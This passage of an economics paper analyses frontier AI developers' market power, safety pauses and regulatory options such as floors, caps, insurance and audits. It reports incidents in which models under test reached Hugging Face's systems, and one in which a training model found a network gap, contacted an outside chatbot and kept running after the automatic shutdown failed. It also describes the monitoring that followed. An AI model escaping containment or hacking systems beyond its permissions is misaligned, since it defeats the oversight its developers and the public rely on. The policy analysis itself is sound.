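Open-weight models limit what leading developers can charge some customers. In November 2026, The Record covered a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, which found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and good enough for the work. The report cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs want to restrict these models, so they have a reason to stress how much companies rely on them. Still, one would expect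 large companies with skilled engineers to be able to switch.

If the chairs succeeded, federal contractors would lose this alternative, and developers would have more market power over them, even if security improved.

The leading developers are also trying to protect their lead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information to detect Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. Less copying would preserve the companies' market power and might also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI wrote in a cybersecurity plan that frontier cyber capability was unlikely to remain concentrated in a small number of American labs.

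Developers' profits do not establish how much market power they have. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. A company with no market power could lose that much, but so could one that charged far more than its running costs and spent the money on training its next model. Calculating Anthropic's margins from its list prices would also require knowing what the tokens cost to process.

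Some of the market power may belong to the developers' suppliers. Bloomberg's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026) asks whether frontier companies will become independent competitors or remain dependent on today's tech giants. A developer that pays a cloud company a high price for computing power could charge high prices and keep little of the money.

A frontier developer probably has considerable market power over customers who need the best model or have built their systems around its products. It has much less over customers who could use an open-weight model. The classic economic models of monopoly assume a single seller, so they fit this market imperfectly, but they are still relevant.

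### What to look for

Each of the four views of how developers choose quality leads one to expect different conduct.

| If this view is right | A developer would |
|---|---|
| Market power keeps quality too low | Sell its best model to whoever pays most and hold back cheaper versions |
| Marginal customers decide | Adjust safety to suit customers who might leave or join |
| Buyers cannot see safety | Spend little on hidden safety until a failure becomes public |
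| Others bear the harm | Sell dangerous capabilities freely, except where it expects to bear the cost |

Free and paid versions are weak evidence for the first view, since firms in a competitive market would offer different versions too. A developer may offer a free version to earn money from advertising and to keep hobbyists from using an open-weight model instead. If the second reason matters, developers should improve their free versions soon after a strong open-weight model comes out.

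Anthropic's prices fit the first view less well. A seller that used reduced versions to separate its customers would charge security firms more for Mythos than for Fable, but Anthropic charges the same for both and vets applicants for Mythos instead.

### Restricted access

OpenAI has also limited access to cyber capabilities. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that developers had to apply to use Aardvark, a tool that finds security flaws. TechInformed described OpenAI's plan to give stronger capabilities to vetted customers who work on cyber defense.

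A developer that cared only about buyers' willingness to pay would not turn criminals away, since some would pay a great deal. Vetting customers therefore counts against the claim that developers entirely ignore harm to outsiders, but it doesn't show that they give that harm its full weight.

Suppose selling to unvetted buyers would cause $100 million of harm to outsiders, and the developer expects to pay for $10 million of it. The developer would turn these buyers away if they brought in $5 million of profit before that payment, but would accept them if they brought in $20 million, even though the harm would be five times that profit.

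Vetting may also have commercial benefits. The organizations that pass it, such as security firms and infrastructure companies, may be the ones that would pay most anyway. Selling to them first would then look much like what the monopolist does in Mussa and Rosen's model. The best way to distinguish vetting from monopoly behavior would be to find out whether developers reject applicants who offer more money than those they approve.

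OpenAI gives a public-interest reason for favoring defenders in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, arguing that they need time to find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. If the policy works, it benefits many people who pay OpenAI nothing. But OpenAI would also earn money by selling to the defenders, so the policy does not show which motive mattered more.

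### Models that nobody can buy

The leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released to any customer. Mussa and Rosen's monopolist would not hold these back, because it makes the most money by selling its best version to the customers who will pay the most for quality. Several other things could explain why developers do.

A developer may withhold a model because it has not finished making it safe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI sets these rules itself, and its leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework.

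Law may add to the pressure. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company says some of these practices go beyond what the law now requires. If so, current law does not fully explain those practices, although the company may be preparing for stricter laws or trying to make such laws seem unnecessary.

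A developer might instead keep its best model for itself, to speed up its own research or to build products that compete with its customers' products. The policy proposal *AI Neutrality* (2026) would limit this by forbidding developers to discriminate unreasonably in price, speed or quality between similar users, including the developer itself. If "unreasonable" were interpreted broadly, the rule could conflict with safety, because a developer may have good reason to test a model internally before selling it.

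Developers also have more ordinary reasons to withhold a model. It may cost more to run than most customers would pay, or the developer may be short of computing power. Withholding it also prevents competitors from copying it by collecting its answers.

The case of Astra, an OpenAI model, helps narrow these explanations. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model and would slow its development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

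OpenAI released the model after this delay, and by December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was its strongest public model. The delay fits concern about harm better than a wish to keep Astra for internal use, because OpenAI restricted its own use as well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of its training and testing jobs involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August. The concern may have been for other people or for OpenAI's own legal and commercial position.

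Publicity, a more cynical explanation, seems to have been at most part of the reason. A company that calls its model dangerous also advertises how capable it is, but this company could have made the same announcement without stopping its own work.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed development twice in 2026. In both cases it stopped work on future models, not sales of existing ones.

The first slowdown followed early evidence about Astra and the July incident in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, of its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra slowdown might be the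 first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Before the incident, it focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run that used tools. Afterward, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a certain capability used tools. It estimated that this added about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

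This is roughly what one would expect if developers undersupply safety that buyers cannot see. No customer could have checked how much of OpenAI's internal training was monitored, and the company spent more on monitoring after a failure became public. But OpenAI had also learned from the incident, and a company that cared a great deal about safety but had underestimated the danger would have done the same.

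The second pause began after an incident on September 20. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a model in a training run that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

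OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. It explained that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on October 1. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running throughout, according to the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

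Neither pause gave any customer a worse product, so neither looks like a monopolist's use of reduced versions to separate its customers. The pauses might fit Spence's model if cautious customers, such as banks, were deciding whether to leave, but there is no public evidence about how many were.

The September pause is harder to explain if developers ignore safety that customers can't see. The incident caused no known damage, and customers would probably never have noticed it, yet OpenAI disclosed it and paused work that mattered to its competitive position. But the company was already facing a Senate investigation over the Hugging Face incident, so it may have expected the new failure to become public anyway and judged that hiding it would be worse.

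The pauses also count against the strongest claim about racing, that competition prevents any developer from slowing down alone. OpenAI did so twice, and reported that it was very costly and delayed its research. But both pauses were short, and OpenAI had a selfish reason to act, because its models had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. A developer might be less willing to pause over a risk only to other people.

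OpenAI has since made its safeguards more permanent. It now trains its models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Customers still cannot check how well these safeguards work. The September shutdown failed a month after OpenAI publicly described its stronger monitoring.

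Anthropic also slowed some of its work after its own incidents. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused nonessential training. Those engineers could otherwise have been improving products that customers pay for.

### Slowing down together

A monopolist could slow development without anyone else's agreement. Frontier developers have discussed slowing down together, which suggests that they worry about losing business to each other.

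Four subscribers to AI services have sued over these discussions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they accuse the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow development and so reducing the value of paid subscriptions. They cite Dario Amodei's September call for slower development, which the other companies' leaders supported the same day. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

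The complaint also cites a July statement by senior employees of several developers, who described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This is evidence against treating any of these companies as a monopolist, but it is not conclusive, because a company that did not want to slow down would also have a reason to blame its competitors.

Public support for a proposal does not prove that the companies made an agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one.

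The plaintiffs compare the companies' conduct with the pace that competition would produce. That benchmark is sound only if AI does little harm to outsiders. If the harm is large, subscribers could be right that a slowdown would give them less for their money, even if it helped everyone else more than it hurt subscribers.

A slowdown could also serve the companies at the public's expense. They might agree to delay expensive improvements that their customers want, call this safety, and keep charging the same prices. If they spent the extra time and money on safety research, that would be evidence against this explanation. So would accepting outside checks on the agreement, since a group mainly interested in profit would have less reason to want them.

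### What outsiders cannot see

Economists could not simply repeat the cable study for AI, because Crawford and colleagues had thousands of local markets to compare. In areas with three packages, for instance, the best one averaged 10.9 in quality where satellite companies carried local channels and 9.5 where they did not. Even this comparison was imperfect, because satellite companies might have chosen to carry local channels in places that were growing quickly.

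AI has only a few frontier developers, and they sell much the same models everywhere. When one releases a better model, its competitors' next models may improve because of the competition or because the field has advanced. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have released in 2026 if Anthropic had not existed, or how long it would have paused if it had been the only developer.

Developers' costs are also hidden, so outsiders cannot tell from a price list whether a developer leaves a feature out of its cheaper plan to protect sales of the expensive one or because the feature costs too much to run. An investigator with access to the company's accounts could tell, at least for running costs.

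Motives are even harder to identify, and the cable study's method would not reveal them. It assumes that a company maximizes profit and estimates the company's costs from what it sells. If a developer held back a model because its leaders feared hurting people, the method would estimate that the model was expensive to supply. Applied to OpenAI in August 2026, it would probably have produced a sudden, large increase in the estimated cost of capability, without showing whether the reason was monitoring, the risk of lawsuits or moral concerns.

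## What a less informed regulator can achieve

A regulator often knows as little about a company as an outside economist does. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, explain that a regulated firm usually knows more than its regulator because it runs production every day and deals with customers directly. They find that the best policy depends substantially on whether the regulator lacks information about the firm's costs or about demand. An AI regulator may also not know how safe a model is or how much it harms outsiders.

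### Floors and caps

The obvious remedy for low quality is a minimum standard. In the worked example, buyers' types are spread evenly from 1 to 2, a version of quality q costs q²/2 dollars to make, and the monopolist supplies quality 2θ − 2 to a buyer of type θ. Suppose a regulator bans every version of quality below 1.

Serving a buyer at a quality of 1 brings in the buyer's virtual value, 2θ − 2, and costs 50 cents, so the seller drops everyone with θ below 1.25. Buyers with θ between 1.25 and 1.5 get a quality of 1, and those above 1.5 get the same quality as before. Total surplus falls from $1 to about $0.97 per potential buyer.

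No buyer gains from this floor. A buyer of type 1.4 gets a quality of 1 instead of 0.8, but the price rises from $0.96 to $1.25, and the buyer's surplus falls from $0.16 to $0.15. In this example, a floor of m reduces total surplus by m³/32, so a lower floor does less harm but still doesn't help.

Besanko, Donnenfeld and White (1987), in *Monopoly and Quality Distortion*, find that in general a quality floor may raise welfare, but may also lower it by excluding some buyers. They also find that a slight price ceiling raises welfare. If the seller can't charge as much to the customers who value quality most, it has less reason to degrade the cheaper versions.

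In the worked example, the best version normally sells for $3. The ideal price ceiling, about $2.32, adds only about a quarter of a cent to total surplus. A ceiling of $2 leaves total surplus unchanged, and a lower one reduces it. The ideal ceiling also reduces the quality of the best version from 2 to about 1.65. Besanko, Donnenfeld and White (1988), in *The Multiproduct Firm, Quality Choice, and Regulation*, likewise find that a price ceiling lowers quality for the buyers who value it most, while a floor leaves it unchanged.

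A floor looks much better if it protects outsiders. Suppose q is safety, and each user does k(2 − q) dollars of harm to other people. A floor of 1 halves the total harm, mostly because the buyers with the least safe versions stop using the product. The floor is worthwhile if k is more than about 6 cents, even though it makes no buyer better off.

When capability causes the harm, the corresponding policy is a cap on capability. In the earlier example, where each unit of capability causes 50 cents of harm, net surplus under monopoly was $0.500. A cap of 1.5 raises it to $0.516, because harm to outsiders falls by 3.1 cents while the combined surplus of buyers and the seller falls by 1.6 cents. If the harm were less than 25 cents per unit, the same cap would reduce net surplus.

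The table shows what happens when the true harm is 50 cents and a regulator sets the cap that would be best if its own estimate of the harm were correct.

| Estimated harm per unit | Cap | Net surplus |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | none | $0.500 |
| $0.25 | 1.67 | $0.509 |
| $0.50 | 1.33 | $0.519 |
| $0.75 | 1.00 | $0.500 |
| $1.00 | 0.67 | $0.426 |

In the example, a regulator that estimates the harm at half its true level still achieves half the possible gain, while one that estimates it at double causes a loss four times as large as the best possible gain. This favors starting with a loose cap, but only because harm in the example rises steadily with capability. If one more step in capability could cause a catastrophe, underestimating the harm would be the worse mistake.

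A shortage of computing power is another reason to be careful with quality floors. *Reduced Quality and an Unlevel Playing Field Could Make Consumers Happier* (Melumad and Ziv, 2004) studies firms with limited capacity, where poorer units use less of it, and finds that requiring high quality never raises welfare. In one case based on the paper's parameters, a monopolist makes about 12 good units and 21 poor ones. If a regulator bans the poor ones, the monopolist can make only 20 units, and welfare falls from about 2,080 to 1,600.

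A developer that has to run a second model to check every answer might similarly serve fewer people. But Melumad and Ziv count only harm to buyers and sellers, and they assume that buyers correctly anticipate average quality, so their result is not an argument against safeguards that protect others.

### When only the developer knows demand

Mäkimattila (2025), in *Inequality-Aware Regulation*, notes that the regulator in Besanko and colleagues' 1987 model knows as much as the firm and is limited only by its tools. The regulator in Mäkimattila's model doesn't know how many customers will pay a lot for quality, which is close to the problem Spence described. It also cares more about the customers who will pay little.

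The solution is to offer the firm a choice of rules. Under the first, the firm sells every version at cost plus a fixed fee. Under the second, it has to sell a basic version below cost but can charge what it likes for better ones.

Suppose again that hobbyists will pay $1 per unit of quality and banks $2. The first rule makes the developer sell a quality of 1 for 50 cents and a quality of 2 for $2, which leaves it no profit. The second makes it offer a quality of 1 for 25 cents. It loses 25 cents on each hobbyist, but it can charge banks $2.25 for a quality of 2 and earn 25 cents on each. The developer will choose the second rule only if more than half its customers are banks, so the regulator can learn whether banks are the majority from the developer's choice and doesn't have to know their share in advance.

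In Mäkimattila's numerical example, the regulator should use the second rule when more than a third of customers are the high-paying kind. The quality of the basic version is then still below the efficient level, but at least as high as an unregulated monopolist would offer. The regulator only has to check that the firm offers this version at the required price, and can ignore the rest of the menu.

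An AI regulator could use the same approach to require developers to offer a cheap plan that includes certain reliability checks. The regulator would still need to know what each version costs to supply, and buyers would need to see the quality they were getting. The economic model leaves out harm to outsiders, so it can't be used to set rules on misuse.

### Two models of a weak safety rule

A regulator also has to choose which company to regulate. A hospital's chatbot may come from a software firm that adapted a frontier developer's model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak rule that applies only to the firm adapting the model can make the final product less safe.

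In the simplest version of their model, the developer raises safety from 0 to some level x at a cost of x². The downstream firm then raises it further to y, at a cost of (y − x)². The product earns revenue of y, which the two companies share in proportions they agree beforehand. If they split it equally, each adds 0.25 without regulation, and safety reaches 0.5. Their formulas then give these results for a floor on the downstream firm:

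| Floor | Developer's contribution | Final safety |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Above 2 | no product | no product |

Without a floor, the developer knows that if it spends less on safety, the product will be less safe and earn less. A floor of 0.4 limits that loss, because the downstream firm has to reach 0.4 even if the developer contributes nothing. By contributing nothing, the developer saves its whole safety budget and gives up only a little revenue.

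Laufer and colleagues recommend regulating both companies. With minimum safety levels of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25, which gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Both wanted to invest more without regulation, but neither could trust the other to do the same.

However, regulating both doesn't help if the floors are too low. With floors of 0.1 for the developer and 0.45 for the product, the developer cuts its contribution to 0.1 and safety falls to 0.45. To avoid this, the regulator has to know roughly how safe the product would have been without any rule.

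In Tsoy's model of one developer and several competing downstream firms, a minimum standard for either the developer or the downstream firms never lowers safety, although a very strict one may drive companies out of the market. Tsoy says this differs from Laufer and colleagues' result because they simplify costs and do not directly model downstream competition and bargaining.

Two assumptions seem to matter most. The first is how downstream firms react when the developer does less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated downstream firm adds the same 0.25 however much the developer does, so any cut by the developer carries through to the finished product. In Tsoy's model, these firms aim for a particular level of safety because they bear the cost of accidents. If they want the equivalent of 100 units of safety training and the developer supplies 40, they add the other 60, so a floor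 below 100 doesn't change the total.

The second difference is when the companies agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer's share of revenue is already fixed when it decides how much to spend on safety, so it can leave that spending to the downstream firm. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and negotiates its fee afterward, so its customers pay it less if it leaves them more work. This timing alone would prevent the backfire, even with Laufer and colleagues' costs, because a floor makes the developer's own safety work more valuable to its customers.

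A frontier developer that trains an AI model and then sets prices resembles the developer in Tsoy's model. One that agrees in advance to share revenue with a partner is closer to the developer in the other model. A regulator would therefore want to read the developer's contracts before deciding whom to regulate.

In Tsoy's model, if a rule makes the developer supply 70 units instead of 40, the downstream firms add only 30, so the total stays at 100 and the product is no safer. The rule may still save money, since the developer's work benefits every firm and the developer may otherwise do too little of it. But it improves safety only if it makes the developer supply more than 100 units. These results assume perfect enforcement and exclude catastrophic risks, so they have little bearing on the dangers that worry AI regulators most.

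### When nobody knows what the developer will learn

So far, each regulator has lacked a particular fact. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers a regulator that doesn't even know what the developer might find out. As the technology advances, the developer privately learns whether it is beneficial or harmful, and decides whether to continue. The developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would with the same information.

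The policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer turns out to learn, charges a fixed fee for taking part, adds no further tax on development, and sets a hard limit on how far development can go.

Suppose a developer that takes AI to level l gains l dollars if the technology is beneficial and loses l dollars if it is harmful. The rest of society gains or loses the same amounts, but loses a further l²/10 dollars in the harmful case. Everyone starts out 60% confident that the technology is beneficial. Koh and Sanguanmoo's formula sets the limit at 5, the level that maximizes the combined expected gain. The fee is $1, the developer's entire expected profit at that level.

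The developer will stop before the limit if its confidence drops below 50%, and the regulator would want it to stop then too. A tax on each step could make it stop too soon. The hard limit stops a developer that is only slightly optimistic. At 51% confidence, this developer would otherwise continue indefinitely, while a regulator with the same information would want it to stop at a level of about 0.2. If it reached level 100, the expected loss to the rest of society would be $488.

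A tax that rises steeply enough with l can prevent this, but one that rises only in proportion to l doesn't, because the developer may learn just enough good news to keep going.

The limit also stops a developer with excellent reasons for confidence, since the regulator can't distinguish it from one that is barely optimistic. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore let the limit move, but only as the regulator's own beliefs change. A regulator with its own testers can safely allow more development than one that relies on the company's assurances.

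To apply this to AI, the regulator needs a measure of l that it can check. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the amount of computation used in training. Their model has a single developer, so it does not cover what happens when a limit in one country causes development to move to another.

### Learning from tests and from insurers

A regulator can also try to make developers act on what they know. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that can test a model's answers but not look inside it. The regulator wants to keep unsafe models off the market without driving away safe ones.

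Suppose a developer pays $9 million to enter the market and earns $10 million only if its model passes a randomly chosen test. A developer that knows its model passes 95% of such tests expects to earn $9.5 million and enters, while one that knows its model passes 80% expects $8 million and stays out. The regulator thus uses what each developer knows about its own model without having to ask for it.

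Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme like this can separate developers perfectly only if any random mixture of failing models would also fail and the set of failing results includes its own boundary. Checklists often break the first condition. Suppose a model must score above 70% on both privacy and accuracy. One model scores 100% on privacy and 50% on accuracy, and another scores the reverse. Both fail, but a developer that sends half of all requests to each would score 75% on both and pass. If the regulator tightens the checklist to prevent this, it also excludes a single model that scores 75% on both.

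The scheme relies on the developer knowing how its model will perform, but developers don't always know. Anthropic, for example, was unaware of its January incident for months. Detecting a failure that happens once in a million tasks would also take a huge number of tests.

An insurer has a stronger reason than most to find out about such failures, because it pays for them. If a policy covers $2 billion of damage and the insurer thinks the chance of a full claim is 1% a year, it has to charge at least $20 million a year. If it can verify that a new safeguard halves the risk, it can cut the premium by $10 million, and the developer will adopt the safeguard if it costs less than that. But if the insurer can't tell safe developers from reckless ones, the premium stays the same, and the developer has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

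*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a law would have to create this market. Conversations with insurers suggested that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of about 6 to 10% of the amount insured. The market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. The article proposes requiring a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owns, because such an insurer would do little to correct the developer's judgment. Developers could instead form a mutual insurer, which they would own together, or the government could make existing insurers share the risk.

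The article takes nuclear power as its model. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases its prices partly on what it finds. A broad requirement to carry about $100 million of insurance would achieve much less, because insurers could wait for claims before working out the risk.

Insurers have priced the risks they anticipated reasonably well, but terrorism in 2001 and pandemic shutdowns in 2020 surprised them. Critics object that insurers will struggle to tell how risky a particular AI company is. The article replies that insurers can still require precautions and charge more for larger operations, which might at least discourage developers from expanding too quickly.

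The author works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. Even on the article's own figures, insurance looks more like a supplement to regulation than a replacement for it. A $2 billion policy would cover only 0.02% of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the insurer would have little reason to care how far losses might exceed $2 billion.

### The European Union's AI Act

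Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. According to an August 2026 report in The Next Web, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers narrow the gap between what a developer and the regulator know about the safety of the developer's model. They are stronger than Singh and colleagues' scheme in one respect, because the Commission doesn't have to rely on developers to stay out of the market voluntarily. But testing a model doesn't reveal what customers would pay for more safety, and it gives only part of the information needed to estimate harm to outsiders.

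The fines may also be too small for the largest risks. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion, so a fine alone would not deter it from saving $2 billion on safety. Losing access to the European market could cost it far more.

Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both had disclosed incidents like the one at Hugging Face, in which models under test hacked other systems. According to an October report by The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission may learn a good deal about models on sale but much less about the stronger ones that developers are still testing.

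The Act also contains a version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's policy. They note that the Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test AI under supervision. A sandbox helps most if the regulator learns enough from it to decide when to widen the sandbox's limits.

### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by December 31.

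An auditor could tell the government or customers what a developer already knows about its safeguards, and it could find problems that the developer has missed. A developer that can prove its model is safe may be able to charge more for it, as in the hidden-safety example, so some developers might have wanted auditors even without the Accord. The Accord matters more for developers that would rather not be audited.

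An audit's effect depends on who sees the results. If only the developer reads the report, customers and regulators know no more than before. The developer also chooses its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

The timetable is also awkward, because minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but not whether those rules meet a common standard. Even a common standard may be too weak. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a low minimum standard was worse than none, though this would apply here only if companies relied on each other's safety work and had already agreed how to share the revenue.

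### A limit on capability

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of rule on November 30, 2026. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, but companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

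This is a cap on q that depends on s. It resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's movable limit, as long as whoever moves it forms an independent judgment of the safeguards. The cap also needs a measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so the rule would set a minimum perplexity.

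Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

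That last objection is serious for any cap. If a rule limits only one source of capability, developers will invest more in the others, and the regulator may end up knowing less than before about what the models can do. Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit works because the developer cannot evade it. A combination of measures, including tests of dangerous capabilities such as hacking, would be harder to evade, but it could run into the problem with checklists.

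Knowing each model's perplexity would mainly give developers and a regulator a better idea of how advanced each company's models are. This could help competitors trust each other, since hidden progress makes a joint slowdown hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But no one would learn from perplexity how much harm a model might do, and the companies need to know that to set the limit in the right place.

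The requirement to show adequate safeguards addresses the gap over safety only if someone outside the companies can reject the evidence. Developers know more than any government about whether their safeguards work, but they suffer only part of the harm if those safeguards fail, so developers who decide for themselves when to raise the limit will probably raise it too soon.
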